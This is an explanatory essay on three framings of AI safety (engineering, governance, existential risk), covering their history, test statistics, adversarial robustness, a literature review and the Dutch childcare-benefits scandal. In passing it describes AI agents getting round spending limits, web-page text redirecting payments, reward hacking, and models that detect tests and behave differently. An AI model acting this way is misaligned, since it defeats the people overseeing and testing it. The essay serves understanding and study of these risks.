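# How the engineering, governance and existential-risk framings of AI safety relate

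## Three ways of thinking about AI safety and where they came from

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and public policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. People in the field disagree about which harms matter most, what counts as evidence of them and who should act. Most of them hold one of three views, or framings, of what the safety problem is. In the engineering framing, safety is a property of a system that people can specify, test and assure. In the governance framing, it is the duty of identifiable institutions to prevent, disclose and repair the harm that AI does in use. In the existential-risk framing, it means preventing AI from causing human extinction or leaving humanity permanently without power over its own future.

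An ordinary product shows how much these views differ. Suppose a company sells a travel-booking AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. A customer gives it her card details and asks for a flight to a conference on 4 March. The airline's website puts the month first in dates, but the agent reads 3/4 as 3 April and buys a non-refundable ticket for that day.

An engineer would want to see the agent's specification and then its error rate. They would ask how often the agent misreads dates, whether it does worse on websites unlike those in its tests, and whether hidden text on a hotel's page could redirect a payment. Engineers also separate the harm, here the lost money, from the hazard, a state of the system that leads to harm when conditions are bad enough. In this case, the hazard is that the agent can make a payment based on a date nobody has checked, though on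 most days this causes no harm.

Someone who takes the governance framing starts with the customer and asks whether she or the company that sold her the agent bears the cost, and whether the company had kept quiet about earlier complaints. They might also ask whether the agent steers people towards hotels that pay commission, or fails more often for customers whose names do not fit the airline's form. In this framing, these count as harms even if the software meets its specification, because the company wrote the specification.

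A person worried about existential risk cares less about the ticket than about what the agent does when something prevents it from booking. They would ask whether the agent tries to get around a spending limit on the card, and whether the customer can stop it halfway. A booking program that gets around the limit is a nuisance, but they worry about far more capable systems with the same tendency, in charge of more than flights, that people could no longer correct or stop in time.

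A socio-technical system is software together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine what it does. For the travel agent, this includes the airline's refund policy and the sales team's bonuses as well as the code. The lifecycle of an AI system runs from design through development, deployment and operation to retirement. The wrong ticket could have causes at several of these stages. Designers may have left out a confirmation step, testers may have tried only European websites, and support staff may have closed the first complaints without reading them.

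### Where each framing came from

The engineering framing is much older than AI. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power developed most of its habits in the decades after the Second World War. Investigators pieced crashed aircraft back together to find the cause, and regulators then changed the rules for every aircraft of that type. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories working on the Minuteman missile devised the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees to estimate the probabilities of nuclear accidents. In 1979, misleading instruments and poor training turned a stuck valve into a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and safety engineers had to pay more attention to operators and organisations. Both industries also came to require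 builders to show that an aircraft or reactor is safe before anyone may operate it.

The governance framing draws most of its ideas from AI ethics, the research community focused on fairness, accountability and present social harms. That community formed in the 2010s among computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists, as courts, employers and welfare offices began to score people with algorithms. It has had its own conferences since 2018, when researchers launched what is now FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and another meeting on AI, ethics and society. At the first FAccT meeting, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, even though the software had not broken down.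 Wang (2024) makes the same point in *Contesting AI Safety* about automated social services, which harm marginalised groups in normal operation.

Writing on existential risk began as speculation. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces it from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, wrote in 1993 that the result might be the physical extinction of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its vocabulary. In a 2002 paper he defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He listed badly programmed superintelligence as an example, meaning by superintelligence an intellect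 much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), praised by Bill Gates and Elon Musk, brought the argument to a general audience.

At first, little evidence supported these ideas. The astronomer Martin Rees likened belief in a coming technological singularity to belief in the Rapture, and Burden, who is sympathetic to the field, calls such scepticism perfectly reasonable for its time. Experimental work grew only after 2014, once deep learning had produced systems that researchers could study.

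### The changing use of the phrase "AI safety"

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was already using the phrase "AI safety engineering" in 2011, but "AI safety" came into wider use in about 2015, according to David Krueger in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. Krueger is a machine-learning researcher who was a founding research director of the British government's AI institute. He thinks people worried about human extinction, among whom he includes himself, adopted the phrase to make their concern respectable by widening the topic to include problems such as self-driving car crashes. He cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research agenda. The safety team at the AI company DeepMind published another agenda in 2018, with categories that would also suit conventional engineering, such as aircraft manufacturing. *AI Safety and AI Alignment*, a set of lecture slides (Krueger,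 2023), reproduces them: specification (define what the system is for), robustness (make it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitor and control what it does).

Krueger recalls that as the term "AI safety" broadened, it became so diluted that some people added the word "existential", though Yarin Gal, who directed research at the institute alongside him, called his own field simply "AI safety". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that the people who coined "alignment" wanted a more precise name for the hard technical problem of building a system that people could trust not to act against them. He says "AI safety" is now shorthand for existential safety again, although it covers a larger set of concerns. This is one insider's recollection, and he presents his account of people's motives as his own view. The 2016 agenda does support his claim that the term broadened, since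 much of it concerns the mishaps of an imaginary cleaning robot.

In 2023 the existential meaning of AI safety reached governments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed it. On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The programme focused on misuse and loss of control of "frontier" models, the most capable of the day. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute that week.

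Critics objected to the summit's choice of subject. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber complained that its idea of safety left out people whom faulty systems had already denied state benefits or asylum, and focused on a future hundreds of years away. Wang recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether it is not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs. The critics have a point about priorities but not about dates, since the organisers were worried about models that companies were already building. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit also touches on present harms, briefly mentioning fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias.

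### From safety to security

Britain was the first to drop the word "safety" from its institute's name. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025) reported this as a retreat. Kyle denied that the work would change. In a written statement ten days after the renaming (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he told MPs that the new name better fitted the priorities the team had always had, and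 that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

"Always" is hard to reconcile with the institute's launch in 2023. As eWeek noted, its stated aim then was to explore "all the risks", including social harms, and the launch announcement gave bias and misinformation as examples. The scientists may well have continued the same experiments, but the official remit dropped the part that reflected the governance framing and kept the part that reflected the existential-risk framing. In the same statement, Kyle said that the country must not ignore risks arising from the models themselves, as opposed to the people misusing them.

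The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said officials had imposed "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The department's list of tasks for the centre includes making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", checking foreign systems for hidden back doors, and opposing burdensome regulation abroad. The list does not include discrimination or loss of control.

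A second American renaming came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, the order keeps the old legal definition of AI, so an agency may now apply the new term to any machine-learning system without showing that it can do anything more than before. Bostrom used the word for a mind far beyond the human, but in federal usage it now covers a program that sorts satellite images. NIST, the standards agency, changed the title of its long-standing topic page on AI to *Super intelligence* (2017) within a day of the order. CAISI, which is part of NIST, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through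 CAISSI partnership* reported in October.

By 8 November, the renamed centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An Associated Press report, published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politicians will now soften or bury its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it money and standing.

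The summits also dropped "safety" from their names but continued to address it. Bletchley was followed by Seoul in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India*, the Delhi Declaration stresses safety and regulation, alongside inclusion and the leading role of developing countries. Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists its two priorities as prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The Swiss president said in Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

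In Britain, the older concern with safety returned after the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute still describes its goal as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It therefore depends on the goodwill of the firms it tests. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). At about the same time, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control over AI systems.

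ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists four guardrails that Burnham proposed. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have reason to be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. The list draws on all three framings. Burnham wants other countries to agree to the guardrails during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

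### "AI ethics versus AI safety"

The three framings are views of the problem that anyone may hold, whereas journalists and researchers often describe the whole field as a quarrel between two communities, AI ethics and AI safety. "AI ethics" corresponds fairly well to the governance framing, although regulators, auditors and liability lawyers also work within it, and few of them would call themselves ethicists. When people contrast "AI safety" with ethics, they usually mean the existential-risk framing.

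That leaves the engineering framing without a side of its own, and people have grouped it differently over time. Krueger describes an earlier distinction between "short-term" and "long-term" safety, which grouped AI ethics with the prevention of car crashes even though the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. Today people tend to count research on robustness as "safety" and so place it opposite ethics. Engineers who certify braking software may have had no contact with either camp.

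Individual researchers also combine the framings. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (December 2023), Krueger argued that developers have too little incentive to pay for safety because it is expensive and a common good. He was concerned about extinction, but his argument was about institutions and incentives, which are central to the governance framing.

Laws and policies divide along different lines again. Wang compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The blueprint combines engineering with ethics. It includes the standard engineering idea of keeping risk below an acceptable threshold in normal operation, along with independent audits and protection against discrimination. SB 1047 was about models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A developer could meet the requirements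 of either text without meeting those of the other.

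## The engineering framing and what tests can show

Engineers who build dangerous machines have a fairly settled routine for deciding whether one is safe enough to use. They write down what the machine must do and must never do, look for hazards, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, build safeguards, check that these work, and monitor the machine in service. MIL-STD-882E, the American military's standard for system safety, is one version of this routine. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, lists the standard's eight steps, including a documented decision to accept whatever risk remains. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, engineers must also assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons as part of the same process.

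### From requirements to monitoring

For the travel agent that bought a ticket for 3 April instead of 4 March, engineers might begin with the requirement that it never pays for a non-refundable ticket until the customer has confirmed the date, with the month written as a word. A tester can tell whether the agent has broken that rule, which would be impossible if the requirement were "book sensibly". Engineers also need to know whether it is the right rule. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as the question "did we build the system right" and validation as "did we build the right system". An agent that asks for confirmation nine times per trip could pass verification and still fail validation, because customers would stop reading the messages.

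The engineers then look for hazards. The agent might use a date that nobody has checked, or read a stranger's web page while it holds the customer's card details. It might also repeat a payment because the airline's site was slow to respond, and so may buy the ticket twice.

Engineers estimate the severity and likelihood of each hazard and deal with the worst combinations first. For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces likelihood with how much control the software has, since nobody has a good way to put a probability on a particular software fault. Slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, reproduce the standard's scoring table. Software that could cause a critical accident scores 1 if it acts on its own and 4 if it only influences a person's decision, with 1 requiring the most checking. One wrong air ticket would probably count as negligible and score 4 in either case, so a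 travel company would need its own scale.

An older edition of the standard, *MIL-STD-882C*, ranks safeguards in order of preference, with designing the hazard out first, followed by safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. To design the hazard out, the travel agent's designers could let it reserve a seat but leave payment to the customer. If they want it to pay, they could add a separate program that blocks the payment when the date on the ticket differs from the date in the customer's message. A warning on the screen is weaker, and a line in the terms and conditions telling customers to check is weaker still. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers give too little attention to designing hazards out.

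Next the engineers test the agent with its safeguards in place. After launch they watch refunds and complaints for failures that the tests missed, and may have to change the requirements.

### What a clean test run can show

If the company tests the agent on 3,000 bookings and it gets every date right, its true failure rate might be zero, or just low enough that no failure happened to turn up. If the agent fails with probability $p$ on each booking, and the bookings are independent, the chance of $n$ correct bookings in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when $p$ is small, the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$.

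With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 bookings. If customers make a million bookings a day, the company cannot rule out 1,000 wrong tickets a day. It would need three million clean tests to bring the bound down to one a day.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of medical studies, warns them not to conclude that a drug is harmless because no cases were recorded, and tells them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. It also notes that the rule works for subgroups. If only 60 of the travel agent's 3,000 test bookings involved websites that put the month first, the bound for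 those websites is 3/60, or 5%, so the company would know very little about the sites on which its agent actually went wrong.

The bound also depends on conditions the company may not be able to check. The tests must resemble real use and be independent of one another, and the agent must behave in a test as it would with a customer.

Tests of AI often fail to resemble real use. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) quotes the conclusion of the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, that risk assessments of general-purpose AI often miss hazards "because test conditions differ from the real world". The same mistake has caused deaths in aviation. Kroll and colleagues recount that when Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, it told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was evidence enough. Boeing did not tell pilots about important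 differences in the airliner. After a series of fatal accidents, regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

Tests provide less evidence when they repeat each other. If testers wrote 30 bookings and reworded each one 100 times, they have 3,000 results but perhaps only 30 independent ones, and the bound could be as high as 10%. Safeguards can also overlap. If the company installs three checks that each miss one wrong date in 100, and they fail independently, one wrong date in a million gets past all three. If they all take the date from the same misread web page, they will miss the same errors, and one in 100 gets through. Kroll and colleagues say that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities together, trusting the manufacturer's figure for each component, and then ignore the risk.

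The agent that customers use must also be the one the company tested. An update to the underlying model can suddenly change the agent's behaviour, and some advanced models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The 3/n rule treats failures as bad luck. But an attacker who finds a sentence that makes the agent pay the wrong account can put it on a thousand hotel pages, however rare such sentences are in ordinary text. Researchers who study adversarial robustness therefore consider the worst input an attacker could choose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a formula:

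$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[W(\theta,x,y)\right],\quad\text{where}\quad W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and $y$ is its correct label. Each pair comes from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of examples that the system is meant to handle. The model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker changes the input by adding a perturbation $\delta$ from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of allowed changes. For each example, $\max$ picks out the change that causes the highest loss, $W$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages $W$ over all examples, and $\min$ picks out the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

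To train such a model, Mądry and colleagues attacked it throughout training. They altered each image slightly in a direction that increased the loss, pulled the result back whenever it left $\mathcal{S}$, repeated this several times, and then trained the model on the altered images. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly. On a harder set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

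If the loss is close to zero for every allowed change, no attack within $\mathcal{S}$ can succeed. But the researchers could only search for damaging changes, and they acknowledged that worse ones might exist. There is also no guarantee outside $\mathcal{S}$. Their $\mathcal{S}$ contained small changes to every pixel, which does not cover a sticker on the road sign or a photograph from another angle. For the travel agent, even writing down $\mathcal{S}$ is hard, since it would have to include every misleading thing a web page could contain.

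### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the agenda that Krueger credits with broadening the phrase "AI safety", also brought worries about advanced AI into this engineering tradition. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only loosely, but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". It uses its imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems.

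Two of the problems come from a badly chosen objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way (negative side effects), and one that earns reward for seeing no mess may disable its own vision (reward hacking). A designer may also have the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, yet it cannot ask the owner about every object (scalable oversight). Other accidents happen while the robot is learning, for instance if it experiments with a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits learned in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

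People who worried about superintelligence already knew some of these problems. Reward hacking, for example, is a general form of what they called wireheading, in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could study accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They acknowledged that a "futurist community", including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had studied similar questions "at a more philosophical level". They planned instead to run experiments on the machine-learning systems of the day.

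Even the vase problem is difficult to solve. A designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but then the robot would try to stop everyone else from changing the room too. It might be better to penalise only changes that would not have happened if the robot had done nothing. But suddenly doing nothing can be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box. On distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues observed that most machine-learning systems are only required to work well when the data they are used on match their training data, a condition "difficult to check and rare in practice".

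A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small computer games on which researchers could compare learning algorithms. It also covered whether people can interrupt an agent at any time. In the first trials, the algorithms learned to collect the visible reward fairly well. As the researchers had expected, they failed when that reward left out something the designers cared about, because nothing in the algorithms dealt with the omission. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the original paper's cleaning robot to explain AI safety. It also says that ordinary software safety engineering methods are not enough for AI.

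### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to find out what published AI safety research is about. They searched the academic indexes Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to a stage of a system's lifecycle, such as "design" or "deploy". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, then read through the results and kept 383.

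When they mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, they found four clusters. The largest contained words about people, health, accountability and society. Another was about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, under safety constraints. The remaining two dealt with classifiers that have to cope with noisy data and with attacks on neural networks. The researchers also sorted the papers by the risks they address:

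| Risk type | What it covers | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings people cannot inspect | 72 | 15.2% |
| System misspecification | Wrong or outdated requirements | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control enforcement | Goals that conflict with what people want | 57 | 12.0% |
| Unsafe exploration | Harm that an agent does while learning | 54 | 11.4% |
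| Adversarial attack | Inputs or training data chosen by an attacker | 49 | 10.3% |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions that change after training | 47 | 9.9% |
| Undesirable behaviour | Tampering with rewards, resisting correction, malevolent superintelligence | 20 | 4.2% |

The counts add up to 475, presumably because some papers address several risks, so the percentages are shares of all the labels rather than of the 383 papers.

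Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering and that people are wrong to equate it with preventing extinction. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test concrete remedies, while a very small fraction deal explicitly with extinction.

The choice of search terms explains some of this. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, whether or not anyone's safety is at stake, so a search for the word is bound to find papers on noise and outliers, the largest category in the table. The researchers discarded papers that gave no safety reason for the work, which reduces the problem but probably does not remove it. They also did not search for "extinction" or "catastrophic", or for "fairness" or "accountability", so papers from the other two framings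 were less likely to turn up.

The review also left out places where people worried about existential risk tend to publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge excluding most preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Their search ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it missed most of the research on agents built from large language models. A paper's topic also doesn't reveal why someone wrote it. For example, a researcher who studies how to make an agent accept correction may be worried about extinction but never mention it in the abstract.

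The review is good evidence that a large peer-reviewed literature treats AI safety as an engineering problem, but it cannot show what share of all AI safety work that literature represents. Its breakdown of papers by method is also awkward for engineers, because only seven of the 383 papers were classed as real-world testing, against 86 that used simulated agents.

### What the framing leaves out

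Every step of the engineering routine depends on the requirements, and engineers have no special authority to decide what these should be. For example, a customer and a company that earns commission on bookings will disagree about what a good booking is. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, call safety in AI "a nebulous concept" and make defining it the field's first task. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly argues that researchers have produced many mathematical criteria for safety and fairness without agreeing on which should take priority.

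The customer also has much less say than the company. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that the 2016 agenda takes the designer's good intentions for granted. If an accident is a departure from what the designer wanted, a harm the designer knowingly accepts is not an accident. Their example is Netflix, which released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued over its subscribers' privacy. American law gives video records unusually strong protection, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have backed down without it. They want the people affected to help set safety requirements, rather than leave this to "a small group of developers and entrepreneurs".

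Safeguards can also fail for reasons outside the technology. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, a failure that testing the monitoring equipment alone would not have revealed. Federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

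Engineers can answer much of this from their own tradition. Validation already means asking whether the requirements are right, and a written requirement is easier to challenge than an unstated one. Kroll and colleagues treat incentives and permanently rushed schedules as hazards that engineers should analyse. Like Dobbe, they belong to the system safety school, which studies whole organisations and does not equate safety with reliable components. Kasirzadeh argues that people who will never agree on the probability of extinction can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits.

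That is true of speed limits, but people disagree sharply about what makes a lending decision fair. A company that profits from a weak requirement also has little reason to let outsiders strengthen it. A good hazard analysis can reveal this conflict of interest, but someone with power over the company still has to act on it.

Systems that act strategically are a harder case. Unlike a worn valve, a capable agent might look for a way around a safety device that stood between it and its goal. Engineers would then have to treat their own product as the attacker in the robustness formula, without knowing what to include in $\mathcal{S}$.

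Engineers and their allies disagree about how seriously to take possible disasters from future AI. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about disasters from hypothetical systems, especially when these questions distract from systems already in use. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, places AI safety within safety engineering but insists that competent risk management must consider unlikely events with very large consequences. Amodei and colleagues expected experiments on practical problems to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

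Kasirzadeh uses aviation to answer the objection that today's fixes will not scale to superintelligence. Simple early aircraft inspections grew into strict rules over decades of learning from failures. That process worked because inspectors could see the faults and because people were left after each crash to investigate it and change the rules. Those who fear loss of control doubt that either condition would hold for a sufficiently capable AI.

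## The governance framing and harms from deployed systems

People who take the governance framing start with whoever was harmed, such as the customer with the wrong air ticket, and identify who could have prevented the harm and must now put it right. Before release, they expect the company that sold the AI travel agent to be able to show that it looked for ways the agent could hurt customers, and that someone outside the sales team could have delayed the launch. After release, they expect it to be able to show how many customers complained and what it changed as a result.

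Complaint letters, internal memos and sworn testimony matter as much as test results here, because they reveal who knew about a problem and when. Averages count for less because they don't show who is harmed. Wang reads Kamala Harris's remark about deepfakes as the question "safety for whom?" An agent that gets 99.9% of dates right may still be unsafe for customers who could not afford a second ticket.

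### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. A division of the tax office pays this benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income, and settles up later. For years it treated parents who had made small mistakes as fraudsters, and many of them fell into poverty. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Tweede Kamer, 2020), a parliamentary committee's report, describes what happened. The government resigned over the affair the month after the report came out.

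Much of the harm came from the law and how officials applied it. Before the benefits law took effect in 2005, the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the division would have to work like a machine and that exceptions would be sand in its gears. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, adds that legislators left an important article of the law unclear. The tax office came to apply the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had made a small mistake could lose a whole year's benefit.

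Suppose a parent received €10,000 in a year and paid €300 less than her share of the childcare fees. The tax office would reclaim the full €10,000. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they would refuse her a personal payment plan, and she would have to repay the money in 24 monthly instalments of about €417. If she could not pay, they could seize her car or force the sale of her home. According to internal memos from 2019, officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for a payment plan on this ground, often without a second official reviewing the case. A common reason was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late.

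Political pressure made things worse. In 2013, after the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch benefits using false addresses, ministers demanded tougher action. The division received €25 million for extra checks but had to recoup it every year by reducing undue payments, and its managers worked to that target until 2019. A new anti-fraud team pursued childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud. The division then stopped benefits for all the parents who used an agency, sometimes mid-year, before investigating them individually.

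The tax office also began using a risk-scoring model in 2013. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how it worked. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see which indicators had raised a score. High-scoring applicants might have to wait for the money and send in documents.

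The authority found that the model used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and that applicants without Dutch nationality were more likely to face a manual check. It also found that the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, contrary to some news reports that it used dual nationality too. However, the tax office kept old records of second nationalities that it didn't need, and its staff looked up nationalities when they investigated organised fraud. The tax office later admitted that low incomes also raised the risk score, NL Times reported.

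The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality data, two of which it also found discriminatory (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The minister accepted its findings.

The number of known victims grew slowly. In 2017, the national ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the division had stopped as a group, and the responsible minister at first thought this was an isolated case. A later commission on compensation put the number of citizens affected in the tens of thousands. It concluded in *Minder beloven, meer doen* that the government was not doing enough to keep its promise to repair the damage.

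### Why a more accurate model would not have prevented most of the harm

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a more accurate model could have ruined more families. The model's task was to find incorrect applications, including those with honest mistakes. A perfect model would have flagged every parent who had made such a mistake, and officials would have applied the rule to each of them. It would have spared parents whose applications were in order from pointless checks and delays. But it would not have helped families who lost their benefit because of the childcare agency they used, since the anti-fraud team picked out those agencies.

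The model also seems to have selected too few applications to explain tens of thousands of victims. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, or 1,200 a year. But the division told investigators that it in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, so the true number may have been higher.

The 2020 committee did not trace how many families first came to officials' attention through the model, because its brief left out risk profiles and blacklists. DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms had played a key part in the scandal. They certainly affected the foreign and low-income applicants whom the model singled out. But a manual check led to financial ruin only when officials then reclaimed the full benefit, under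 a rule that a programmer could not have changed.

Accuracy would not have made the nationality indicator lawful either. The tax office removed it in 2018 because it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. The authority objected to its use even when it did help, because the unequal treatment was out of proportion to the aim and the tax office could have used less intrusive information.

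### Systems that do not work

The Dutch model may have done roughly what its designers wanted. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many deployed systems do not, and that critics of AI overlook this as often as its sellers do. For example, a debate about whether a hiring tool is fair tends to assume that the tool can recognise a good employee. People can weigh a product's benefits against its harms if it works, but a product that doesn't work should not be on the market. Raji and colleagues think that whether a product works is often easier to measure, and harder to dispute, than a claim about ethics.

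They started from a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. From it they selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which someone had reported harm from a failure of the technology, and used these to define four types of failure:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No data could support the prediction | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face |
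| Engineering failures | Poor design, careless construction or a missing safeguard | A smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave |
| Post-deployment failures | Conditions or users differ from what designers expected | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Communication failures | The seller claims more than the product can do | An "AI" bookkeeping service in which human accountants did most of the work |

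Raji and colleagues count a missing appeals process as an engineering failure, in the same group as the smoke alarm. In Idaho, a state formula suddenly cut the care allowances of people with developmental disabilities. The officials who heard their appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result. An engineer would recognise this as a safeguard that does not work, because no one hearing the appeal can correct a mistake in the disabled person's allowance.

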